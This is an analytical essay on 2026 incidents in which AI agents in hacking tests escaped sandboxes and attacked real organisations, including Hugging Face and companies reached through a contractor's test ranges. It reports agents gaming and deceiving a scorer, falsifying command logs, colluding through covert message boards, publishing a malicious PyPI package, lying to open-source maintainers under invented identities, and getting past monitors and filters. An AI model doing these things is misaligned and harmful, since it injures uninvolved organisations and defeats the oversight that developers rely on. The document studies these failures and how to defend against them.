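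The responders first blocked the method they had found but left Artifactory in the environment, and agents found another method within two days. OpenAI did not remove Artifactory altogether until 20 July. The first response resembled that of elspood's client, who added a filter each year for the previous year's attack.

The review should also cover an unpatched system, although it did not cause the break-in at Hugging Face. The Artifactory flaws used in that attack were zero-days, so there was no patch to install. But on 19 July, agents took over one of OpenAI's machines by adapting an existing exploit they had downloaded for a publicly known flaw in its Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. OpenAI states that this was separate from the chain of events that led to Hugging Face. Even so, OpenAI was running software with a known flaw on a machine close to agents it had asked to hack.

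Credentials at both companies gave too much access. At OpenAI, one shared credential let agents from unrelated tasks come into contact, and a flaw let them use it to become administrators. At Hugging Face, machines that opened files from strangers held credentials that gave deep access to its systems. Users had also left their own credentials in public. OpenAI's clean-up missed signing keys that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and on 19 July agents running a different model found the keys and used them to regain administrator access.

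Technology doesn't explain the missed warnings as easily. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI says more mildly that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The events of 27 June support Axios' account, since the responders had already established that the agents were using Artifactory to get into the network. But in a blameless review, investigators would ask why letting the test continue seemed reasonable that day. The purpose of the test was hacking, and an on-call responder may have had no rule for deciding when it had gone too far. OpenAI has since promised such rules, along with clearer authority to stop a test.

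Hugging Face had not chosen a suitable AI model for investigating an attack before it needed one. Its staff wanted help reading more than 17,000 recorded attack events, but commercial models blocked the work, so they had to switch to an open-weight model. The company now advises other defenders to choose such a model in advance. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

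### The alignment review

An alignment researcher would want to know why agents with a test to complete attacked anyone outside it. The best evidence comes from the METR and Redwood investigation. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. Most transcripts were far too long to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's publicly available model, to analyse them. About 5% of the attacking agents had run on that same model, and the rest on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The investigators say they found no sign of GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them but might not have noticed if it had.

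#### Why agents tried to learn how the test was scored

Many of the tasks were impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's own tests, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with impossible tasks kept searching their surroundings for another way to score.

Within hours of setting up the main board, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could calculate the correct flag for any task. They could have passed by submitting it, but their instructions said that they would fail if they used any method other than the intended flaw. The agents also inferred from the published paper on ExploitGym that a scoring program would read their transcripts to check this, but OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

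Hundreds of agents then spent days trying to defeat a check that didn't exist. Some tried to replace the target programs with easier ones. Others looked for ways to alter their transcripts or interfere with the scoring. Because an agent stops running once it submits, several set up scripts to report back to the board when the scorer examined their work. One script revealed the start of the command that ran the scorer.

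This search led to the attack on Hugging Face. An agent had noticed a restricted dataset there, with records of another model's attempts at similar tasks, and asked the board for credentials. Wijk and colleagues conclude that agents mainly hoped to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI and Fortune (2026) say the agents were looking for solutions. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that an early public account was edited to replace a claim about answer keys with a weaker one.

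Among 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, an automated analysis found that 97 mentioned information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 mentioned solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully. Their conclusion that the agents were mainly interested in the scorer is still more convincing, because an agent that can already calculate the flag has little use for an answer key, except perhaps to find a plausible method to show the scorer. The motive affects the remedy, because a developer can stop the theft of answers by keeping them out of reach, but agents that study how they are checked may also find a way around the next check.

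#### Why most of the board joined in

Of the 1,200 agents that used the board, 700 joined the attack. Board users were a small share of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched (no more than 6%, if that means at least 20,000), and most of them had impossible tasks and a lot of computing time left. Participation was higher among the 533 agents already on the board when the attack began, more than 90% of which joined.

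Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One continued anyway, reasoning, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another declined to take part because the activity was malicious. A third vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner under false pretences, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. Such objections rarely changed what agents did. A search of all the transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them did so. Some treated reporting as somebody else's job, and some saw no way to do it. The channel that Wiser Human tested for raising concerns in the blackmail scenario might have helped here, though nobody has tried it on agents that are encouraging one another.

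Several agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own task, after others argued that the results could save hundreds of others. An agent that cared only about its own score would not usually do this, although many of the volunteers had already concluded that they couldn't pass. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour generalised from training in which agents benefited from working together through an official tool. This is plausible, but Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to investigate training, so there is no independent check on it.

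#### What training had rewarded

OpenAI searched its training records and found examples of similar behaviour that had been rewarded. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. It found a flaw in the setup, copied the hidden library and received full credit. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no way to set one. The agent took over the machine it was running on, changed the time and earned a reward.

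Agents tried to probe the surrounding infrastructure more often as the training run that OpenAI examined went on. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly flat, but the rate of more serious ones, such as those passing data to other agents, rose sharply. This is what we would expect from the earlier argument about training as a search. These trends don't show how much each reward contributed to the July attack, and only OpenAI has seen the underlying records.

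These findings fit reward hacking much better than scheming. The agents hid things mostly from an automated scorer, and they described the deception openly in their reasoning. The investigators found only rare and weak attempts to deceive people, and no goal beyond passing the test and helping other agents pass. In Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, calls the incident a major warning shot and says it might be the last. It is the kind of demonstration lc asked for. It shows that agents will attack outsiders in pursuit of a score, but does not show that they have long-term aims of their own.

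### What each review leaves unexplained

The two reviews agree on the facts but explain different ones.

| Fact | Security review | Alignment review |
|---|---|---|
| Agents got out of a closed sandbox | A permitted server had unknown flaws | Explains why they looked for a way out, but not why there was one |
| OpenAI let the test continue after 27 June | Staff had no clear rule for stopping it | No explanation |
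| A new message board appeared two days after the rebuild | The server still let agents write to shared storage | Training may have reinforced the habit |
| Agents chose Hugging Face | Credentials lay exposed, and its servers had flaws | They expected to find information about the scorer |
| Nearly every agent on the board joined | No explanation | Impossible tasks, the example of other agents and training in teamwork |
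| Hugging Face stopped the attack before OpenAI noticed it | Better detection, and an intruder that was easier to recognise | No explanation |

A security engineer most needs an alignment review to understand why the message board returned. Recovery normally means removing whatever the intruder left behind, and on 6 July OpenAI started again with an empty server. But OpenAI had trained the research model while the first board and the route to the internet were open. Anything the model had learned from them was in its weights, which the rebuild didn't change. That may be why agents recreated the board so quickly. The investigators' account also supports a simpler explanation, in which the agent that started the main board discovered through about seven hours of trial and error that folder names could carry messages.

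The reviews also recommend different repairs. Removing the path through Artifactory would have protected Hugging Face from this attack, but OpenAI would still have had a model that attacks its surroundings when it gets stuck. Better training would make that less common but wouldn't fix the shared credential, which a human intruder could have used just as well. Removing the 198 tasks that no model could solve would have required neither speciality, and it would have given most of the agents on the board much less reason to go there.

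OpenAI argues that its released products are safer than these test agents. Its own preliminary experiments suggest that using the instructions and surrounding software from those products can reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. If that reduction applied evenly to the 700 attackers, about seven would remain. A single agent found the 14 credentials and also built the first malicious dataset, so seven could be enough to start an attack, even if they would spread it more slowly.

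Both reviews depend on records that the agents were trying to falsify. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had made a command appear to do something other than what it did. All the cases the investigators noticed were small tests aimed at the scorer. A security engineer would conclude that an agent's activity log has to come from outside its sandbox, like the invoicing company's log, which a separate program writes. An alignment researcher would add that the agents didn't tamper with their written reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read it. If developers begin to score that reasoning, it may become less honest.

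After an attack like this, security reviewers want the model shut down, while alignment reviewers want to study it further. By 23 July OpenAI had reported that the research model's family was shut down and its weights locked away, although it found another version running on 29 July. This was sound containment, but it meant that Wijk and colleagues couldn't run the main model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. To find out why the agents attacked, somebody would have to run the model again under changed conditions, for instance with only solvable tasks or without a message board. According to The Decoder, METR wants such investigations to examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs and whether the developer's remedies address the cause. OpenAI would need a sealed environment for these experiments, without a package server that has a route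 to the internet, as the original one had.

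## Cybersecurity tests that reached real organisations

Anthropic, Meta and Google each confirmed within ten weeks of the break-in at Hugging Face that their models had entered other companies' systems during hacking tests. According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), OpenAI's agents had exploited an unknown flaw to get onto the internet, whereas configuration errors gave Anthropic's and Meta's models access.

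Losses like these fall under operational risk, the risk of loss from failed processes, people, systems or suppliers, with or without an attacker. If two programmers at the invoicing company each assume the other has renewed a certificate, and the website goes down, the company suffers an operational loss. A security engineer who starts by asking who might attack could easily have overlooked the hacking tests, because everybody involved wanted them to go well.

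### How an exercise becomes an intrusion

All three developers used test environments from a contractor called Irregular. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a flag from another machine.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes in detail one scenario that tested whether a model could help a malicious employee get into the production (live) database of a medium-sized company. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company and checked whether a real company or website already used it. They missed a little-known domain, which meant the exercise could go wrong.

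1. The instructions gave the model the company's name and the internal addresses of the simulated target.
2. In a few runs the model had trouble reaching that target and looked for the company elsewhere.
3. The test machine had an internet connection that it wasn't supposed to have, so the model found the real domain.
4. The real site had weak security. The model got in, took credentials and reached a production database.

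The shared name would have done no harm without the connection. If the name had been unique, the model would not have found that particular company, but it might have found another.

Companies pay human penetration testers to attack their systems under rules of engagement, which are written limits that both sides agree on before the test. The rules specify which systems the tester may attack, which methods she may use, when she must stop and whom to call. The owner of the systems has to give permission, since without it the test would be an ordinary break-in. If a tester hired by the invoicing company found that an address on her list belonged to another firm, she would stop and phone, because her client can't give permission on that firm's behalf.

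The models had much less information. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, and set no limits on where it could look for the flag. The false claim about internet access was probably worse than not mentioning the internet, because it made every real system the model reached look like part of the exercise. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had said clearly which systems were in scope. The agents that attacked Hugging Face give some reason to doubt this, since many of them acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and carried on.

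Anthropic also admits that a test range full of fictional companies can look low-risk because nothing inside it is real. The assets at risk were outside the range and belonged to people who didn't know about the test.

### One contractor and four developers

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs, starting on 23 July. By the next day, it had found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems. Irregular told OpenAI about a similar case on 29 July (OpenAI, 2026) and told Google in late July.

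| Developer | When it became public | Model | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July, in its own report | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model | Broke into three organisations, in incidents dating back to April |
| OpenAI | 4 August, in its own report | Not named | Exploited a website and used credentials it found to operate the site |
| Meta | 5 August, after a press report | Muse Spark 1.1 | Exploited a flaw at one company |
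| Google | 18 September, after questions from The Wall Street Journal | A version of Gemini that Google didn't identify | Broke into three companies in May, by guessing passwords at one and using exposed credentials at two |

Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and said little else at first. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites an unnamed source who said the model had also changed the company's internal systems.

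Google had known about its case for weeks. Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026) reports that Google chose not to announce it because the model did no damage and disconnected once it detected the mistake. Google compared the episode to a bug bounty, but the comparison is weak because companies that offer bounties invite people to look for flaws, and these three had not. Google did inform the three companies and the federal authorities, which probably mattered more to the companies than a public statement would have. Outsiders had a clue in August, when ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* noted that Irregular listed Google as a customer.

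The four competing developers had bought tests from the same supplier, so its mistake affected all of them. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance per year that its contractor leaves a test connected to the internet. With four contractors whose mistakes are independent, the chance that all four developers are affected in the same year is 1 in 160,000. If they share one contractor that makes the same mistake for everyone, the chance is 5%. Each developer's own list of risks would show 5% either way, so only somebody who looks across the industry would notice the difference. Sharing a supplier did help with the response. Once Anthropic had found the problem, Irregular could fix its environment for every customer and knew whom to warn.

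The division of work between developer and contractor made the mistake harder to catch. Anthropic supplied the prompt, Irregular supplied the environment, and Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between them. Either side could have tested the connection or read the logs more thoroughly. Anthropic says it is now approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That is a sensible rule for anyone who runs a model in someone else's environment, because when two organisations share responsibility for a check, each can easily leave it to the other.

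Irregular points out that the incidents were hard to detect. They occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps and among many permitted attacks. Anthropic's six runs amount to about 1 in 23,500. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them by reading transcripts at random, a reviewer would need to read a fraction f of the total, where

(1 − f)^6 = 0.05, so f = 0.39,

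or about 55,000 transcripts. But nobody has to read transcripts to learn that a machine which should be offline has connected to an outside address. In a test without internet access, a single such connection is a fault, whatever the model was doing at the time.

It is still unclear how many organisations the models reached, and The Record noted that Irregular gave no total. Irregular says that all the disclosures stem from one scenario and one underlying issue, and its spokesperson repeated this about Google's case in TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*. But Anthropic says that its three incidents came from three different scenarios, and it describes a shared name in only one of them. Irregular's account, which concentrates on the shared name, mentions two real sites, while Anthropic and Google each counted three organisations.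 Some of these may be the same, since Irregular says that several customers' models attacked the same domain.

### What the models took to be real

The models' written reasoning is not always reliable, but it gives some evidence of what they "believed", which here means what the models treated as true in their reasoning.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the company with the shared name in four runs. In each run, it eventually recognised in its reasoning that the systems were real, and in two it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise. It continued the attack in all four, taking credentials and getting access to several hundred rows of production data.

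Claude Mythos 5 found setup instructions for new programmers at a fictional company. The instructions included installing a package from PyPI, the public registry for Python software, but no package of that name existed. The model inferred that if it published a package under that name, the company's machines would install it. The easiest attack on the invoicing company's coding agent also relied on a name that anyone could claim on a public registry.

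The model needed an email address to open a PyPI account and a phone number to get the email address. It tried several ways to get money for a phone number, failed, and then found an email provider it could use for free. The malicious package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including a security company's malware scanner. The package sent the company's credentials back to the model, which used them to get further into the company's systems.

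Early in the run, Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, because it didn't recognise the authorities behind the websites' security certificates and the date on the systems was in 2026. The certificates were genuine and the date was correct, but both were presumably newer than the model's training data. The model never reconsidered this conclusion, and when automated scanners began to install the package, it took them for actors in the exercise.

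Anthropic's internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after working out that the machine belonged to a cloud account unconnected to the exercise. Google says that Gemini also stopped in all three of its cases. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, says in Republic World's *Google Gemini Hacked 3 Companies in Cybersecurity Test* that the model had thought the websites were within the scope of its test. Rediff quotes her as saying that it "acted appropriately", which is generous because the model had already guessed a password to get in.

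An alignment researcher needs to separate these cases because they call for different remedies. If a model attacks a real company only because its operators told it that nothing was real, a truthful prompt may be enough, but if it continues after recognising that the company is real, its training needs to change. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. This description fits the research model's run, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well. Mythos 5 raises a different concern because it settled a doubtful question, on poor evidence, in the way that let it continue with the task. Anthropic agrees that the lengths it went to were "short of ideal behavior" whatever it believed.

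The models in these incidents behaved badly because they mistook the real world for a test, whereas researchers usually worry that a model will behave well because it recognises a test. A criminal could cause the same mistake outside a laboratory by telling a model that everything it sees is simulated. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in these incidents.

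These distinctions matter little to the company with the shared name. An outsider has had its credentials and access to its data, so it has to change the credentials, check for anything the intruder left behind and decide whom to tell, whether the model thought the attack was a game or knew it was real. The company does benefit if the model stops early, and if the operator, unlike a thief, tells it about the intrusion and provides a record of what happened. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the intrusion.

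### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, had an incident in the same month for a different reason. It had deliberately connected its agents to the internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agents needed to download tools, and AISI wanted to know what they could do under the conditions a human attacker would have. It had also switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's own infrastructure but did not stop them from reaching other systems on the internet.

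The test compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, in 122 runs with seven models. On 28 July AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. They later found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
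|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the worst incident, Mythos 5 searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for words connected with the scenario. According to AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes, it found a real open-source project and apparently mistook it for part of the task. It proposed a change containing malicious code and emailed the project's maintainers under invented names. When a member of the public warned that the change contained malware, the model denied it. It then used a second false identity to support the change, and timed the message to look independent. A human maintainer rejected the change.

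GPT-5.6 Sol's actions were milder. It reused a GitHub token that another developer's agent had left in public and exposed a server holding attack code to the internet, though the setup didn't work. AISI found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

The rules of engagement in AISI's prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems that were out of scope, but they didn't specify what the agents could use the internet for or prohibit deceiving people. AISI writes that models with alignment training hadn't clearly needed such instructions before. In some runs, an error in the prompt also made the task look impossible within the rules. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly working on impossible tasks, but AISI's agents sometimes broke the rules even when they had everything they needed to solve the task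 properly.

There was also an operational failure. AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and it admits that it didn't revisit this decision quickly enough as models improved. It was therefore still accepting a residual risk that had grown since it was last assessed. One warning came from AISI's own report on 21 July, a week before the alert, that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

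The table's misbehaviour rates, 21% of runs for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, aren't reliable estimates for either model because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI says the 19 actions came mainly from a single sustained line of activity. If that agent had stayed within the rules, some of the other runs might have had no misbehaviour, including GPT-5.6 Sol's, which relied on a token left by another agent.

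The five other models had fewer than nine runs each on average, so their clean records are weak evidence. The count also gives the same weight to a sustained deception and to a server that never worked. Because the tests ran with the filters off and the internet open, the figures don't measure how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

It is also unclear what the agents believed. AISI calls its evidence on this mixed and can't say when the agents recognised that they were acting on the real world. AISI titled its October follow-up "Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident", attributing more of what happened to the model than Anthropic did in its own cases.

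### What three ordinary checks would have prevented

Many companies already take three precautions that are directly relevant to these incidents. They review a contractor's work before relying on it, check who controls each name and address in a test, and block outgoing traffic by default, allowing it only to approved destinations.

| Incident | Supplier review | Ownership check | Default block |
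|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the company with the shared name | Would prevent it if the reviewer tested the connection | Would prevent it | Would prevent it |
| Malicious package on PyPI | Would prevent it if the reviewer tested the connection | Would help only if the tester had claimed the package name | Would prevent it |
| Scan of 9,000 targets | Would prevent it if the reviewer tested the connection | Would not help | Would prevent it |
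| AISI's runs | Would not help, because AISI ran the test and had opened the connection itself | Might help a little, because the agent found the project by searching for words from the scenario | Depends on what AISI approves |

A supplier questionnaire would have missed the open connection, because neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about it. To find it, a reviewer would have had to try reaching an outside address from the test machine, which takes seconds. Somebody should repeat this check before every batch of runs, because Irregular typically has only 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation and often changes the settings between experiments.

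Irregular did check ownership, but only by looking for anybody else using the name. The result of such a check can be wrong, and it can go out of date when somebody registers a new domain. Irregular now plans to repeat the check continuously. It would be simpler to use only names that the tester has registered. That rule would also have covered the package on PyPI. Nobody owned its name, so a search for an existing owner would have found no problem, but Mythos 5 could not have published anything under the name if Irregular had already claimed it.

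Blocking internet access by default, with no approved sites, would have prevented every incident at Irregular. Semafor reports that Irregular has since cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests. A full block is harder for AISI because its agents need outside tools. If AISI approved GitHub, an agent could still propose malicious code there, so AISI would have to allow only downloads or copy the tools into the range beforehand. Even then, the approved server could have flaws, as OpenAI's package server did. AISI is now building finer network controls and monitoring that can stop an agent during a test.

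Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet and a model without it may look less dangerous than it is. Testers can avoid part of this problem by simulating the outside world as well. In September AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Because the attacks were simulated, AISI did not have to rely on a real maintainer to reject the code.

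## Did the laboratories neglect basic security?

From August 2026, many people in computer security said that the AI laboratories had made elementary mistakes and then presented the results as a new kind of danger. This complaint is partly about the laboratories and partly about their models. A company can leave out a well-known control and also have a model that attacks strangers, so bad security doesn't show that the model was fine.

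### What the practitioners said

In Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority*, David Sancho of the security company TrendAI objected to headlines about AI "breaking free". He wrote that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had pursued the objectives people gave them in environments that were less reliable than expected, and had not developed malicious intent or suddenly become uncontrollable. He credited Salvatore Stolfo with observing that none of the models "went rogue". In *The Frontier Models Were Doing Their Jobs*, Obsidian Security went further and denied that either company's incident involved a new attack technique or an alignment failure. In its view, a misconfiguration gave each agent access it shouldn't have had, and the agent kept working on its task.

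Other critics focused on the test environments. Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of Acalvio, says in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* that when a safety test depends entirely on its environment staying secure, the vulnerability is the environment, not the model. Robert Costello of Merlin Group told Axios that he would expect the leading AI companies to set the standard for systems that account for human error. Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, believed that even an open-weight model from 2025 could have escaped this way with suitable hacking software built around it. He thought people were surprised only because they had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure.

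In October the trade publication CSO Online published interviews with about half a dozen practitioners. *The Agents Didn't Go Rogue* (Hermes, 2026) summarises the interviews on a blog written by a language model, so its versions of their remarks may not be exact. According to this summary, Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute blamed the Hugging Face break-in on badly configured containment rather than the agents' cleverness, and Dan Wallach of RAND complained that the break-in went unnoticed for days. The practitioners also thought that laboratories reject advice from people who have built sandboxes for decades because the laboratories treat cybersecurity as a branch of AI safety, in which they consider themselves the experts.

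In Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests*, Snehal Antani, who runs the security company Horizon3.ai, criticizes the laboratories' publicity as "fear-mongering" and says practitioners are rolling their eyes. His company had a breakout in 2019, when a prototype agent on a co-founder's home network found the administration page of a sound card, looked up the default password online and logged in. A misconfigured firewall then let it scan systems it wasn't supposed to reach. Evan Peña of Armadin described a simple hacking exercise in which an agent tried to break out of its virtual machine because it reasoned that the flag it had to find might be on the host computer.

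Antani and Peña would treat agents like insider threats, giving them few permissions and recording everything they do. Vincent, in *The key to agentic security*, thinks the comparison with employees soon fails, because agents lack the common sense and predictable motives that many security practices rely on. But all three would limit what an agent can access, whatever anyone believes about its character.

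### Instructions in place of limits

Alderson gives the most detailed version of the criticism in an essay on his website. He distinguishes AI safety, where a filter that usually works is still useful, from security, where the fix for a known flaw has to work every time. Nobody would say that a programmer had fixed an SQL injection flaw if the patch worked only 99.99% of the time. Alderson suspects that people used to unreliable systems have brought the looser standard into security.

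His example is a claim by Boris Cherny of Anthropic that the company had "largely solved" prompt injection in practice. According to the benchmark that Cherny cited, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5, the best model, 2% of the time. If the attempts are independent, the chance of success on each one is

1 − 0.98^(1/15) = 0.00135,

or about 1 in 740, and an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 515 attempts. Alderson gets roughly 500 and points out that chip makers redesigned their hardware over an attack on encryption that needed hundreds of millions of measurements. Security engineers do use controls that work only some of the time, such as spam filters and virus scanners. But they try not to let one of these stand alone between an attacker and something valuable.

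Tech Trenches' *How Four AI Labs Breached Nine Real Companies* describes a small example of the same mistake. The programmer who wrote it told his coding agent in capital letters never to publish changes without permission, and it did so anyway. He blames himself, because he gave the agent the right to publish and then asked it not to use that right. Similarly, the prompt in Anthropic's hacking tests said that the model had no internet access, but the network did not block it. In TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, Sai Molige of the security company Forescout makes the general point that instructions can't compensate for weak infrastructure.

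A second model that checks the agent is better than an instruction, because the agent can't simply ignore the check. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic says the filters on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the incidents it disclosed in July. But a checking model can also make mistakes. Anthropic's coding tool has an "auto mode", in which a model decides whether each of the agent's commands may run. Willison describes an attack by the researcher Johann Rehberger, who reported that it got past auto mode 80% of the time. In a few runs, the agent detected that it had started a malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

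Fixed software can also fail if it works by recognising bad content. ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* describes an OpenAI agent that published a secret access key on GitHub and got past a security control by splitting the key into pieces. A control that denied the agent access to the key would not have depended on recognising it.

The laboratories knew this principle before the disclosures. In May 2026 Anthropic published *How we contain Claude across products*, which recommends hard limits on what an agent can reach and notes that credentials kept out of a sandbox can't leak from it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) followed in June. By then Claude models had broken into real organisations during tests, and nobody at Anthropic had noticed. Anthropic evidently took less care with the tests it bought than with its own products.

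Other businesses are no better. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Most agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. Yet only about a quarter named an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, making it the least common choice, and 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before the right safeguards were in place. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio says this happens because companies that don't want to disrupt a useful agent plan to restrict it once they understand it better, but rarely do.

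In the spring Jurgen Kutscher of Mandiant, a security firm that Google owns, had made a similar complaint about businesses. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Rush is Reviving Old Cybersecurity Mistakes, Mandiant VP Warns*, he says they worry about new threats such as the poisoning of language models while forgetting basic controls. His testers were surprised to find an unencrypted connection between an AI system and a browser at a financial company. The laboratories' habits may therefore have been quite normal, but that is a weak defence for organisations that had switched off their models' safeguards and asked the models to hack.

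### Whether a sandbox can hold a capable agent

The usual reply to the critics is that OpenAI did have a sandbox and that its agents found previously unknown flaws in it. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, addressed this question on 30 September in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026). He says he normally tries not to work on AI and is mostly refereeing other people's arguments.

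Green's account of the July incident contains evidence for both sides. He mentions the zero-days in the package server, but also the message board that OpenAI ignored in May and the kernel flaw it left unpatched. He suspects that the known incidents may be only a small part of the total, because outside investigators keep finding traces of agents on public websites.

Security engineers assume that any large program has undiscovered flaws, and they plan for what an attacker could reach by exploiting one. The zero-days therefore don't explain why a server that hacking agents could attack also had a route to the internet.

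A more technical reply concerns virtual machines, which imitate a separate computer to isolate whatever runs inside them from the real one. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a researcher who had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber try to break out of one. The model succeeded often enough to convince the researcher that off-the-shelf virtual machines have too much attack surface to contain a modern agent with hacking skills. Even a display adds to that attack surface.

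A reader of Schneier's blog posted a result with Firecracker, a virtual machine deliberately designed to have a small attack surface. The agent froze the computer but didn't escape, though the tester thought it might have with more time. A stronger agent can escape from environments that used to be adequate, so the model's capability still matters even if Ptacek is right in his guess that a 2025 model would have been enough. But the Firecracker result also supports the critics, because choosing a product with a smaller attack surface is traditional security advice.

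Even if each agent were perfectly isolated, software outside the sandbox could still act on its output and cause harm. Researchers presented seven sandbox escapes in coding tools where the agent stayed inside and trusted software outside acted on what it produced. *AI agents need boundaries they can't override*, an SC Media column by someone who works with those researchers, concludes that the boundary has to include every system that trusts the agent's output. The invoicing company would have this problem if its release server automatically ran a file that the agent had written.

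Green describes what could happen when the other system is also an agent. In a passage Willison quotes, Green points out that OpenAI's agents were in separate sandboxes but left instructions for one another in a shared package cache, and that these instructions changed what the recipients did. If people's personal assistants did the same through email or shared documents, the result would have the ingredients of a worm, a program that spreads itself from machine to machine. OpenAI has shown that self-replicating prompt injections are possible, though Green had not seen one outside a laboratory. Sandboxing each assistant separately wouldn't prevent this, because people use assistants to read and write email.

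Persistence is a further difficulty. Peña calls agents "relentless", and many defences work partly because human attackers get bored or run out of money. Suppose a barrier gives way to 1 attempt in 1,000. A person who makes 20 attempts a day would need 50 days on average and would probably go elsewhere first. If 1,200 agents make one independent attempt each, the chance that at least one gets through is

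1 − 0.999^1,200 = 0.70,

and this might take them an hour. Copies of one model tend to try similar things, so the true figure would be lower. On the other hand, the July agents posted their discoveries for others to use, so one success was enough. Barriers that merely slow an attacker down are therefore worth much less than they used to be, whereas a cable that isn't there stops 1,200 agents as well as it stops one.

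Not all security experts expected this. In Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue*, the computer scientist James Mickens says his group published a paper in 2025 on making sandbox escapes harder, and some people told them they were guarding against science fiction. Luke Hinds, who runs the company nolabs, expected a breakout like the one in July. But in Deslandes (2026), *The security industry is unprepared for AI agents*, he says that agents have outpaced the industry's habit of guarding a perimeter. Hermes' claim that containment is a solved problem is too strong, because although disconnecting a machine is a solved problem, agents are useful mostly because people connect them to things.

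### Assigned goals and forbidden means

Sancho is right that the agents were working on tasks that people had given them. But alignment researchers can call a model misaligned even if it has no malicious intent, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face. Sancho himself writes that OpenAI's model seems to have recognised the boundary and treated it as an obstacle. A salesman who burgles a competitor to meet his quota is also pursuing an assigned goal, and his employer would be wrong to discuss the competitor's locks without also discussing his conduct.

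It has also become harder to deny any alignment failure in Anthropic's case. In July the company considered its incidents closer to an operational failure. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic then reviewed about 481 million transcripts, found a fourth incident from January, and published a reassessment on 9 September that named two faults in its models' behaviour. These were biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify its actions, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing the task even when this leads to harm.

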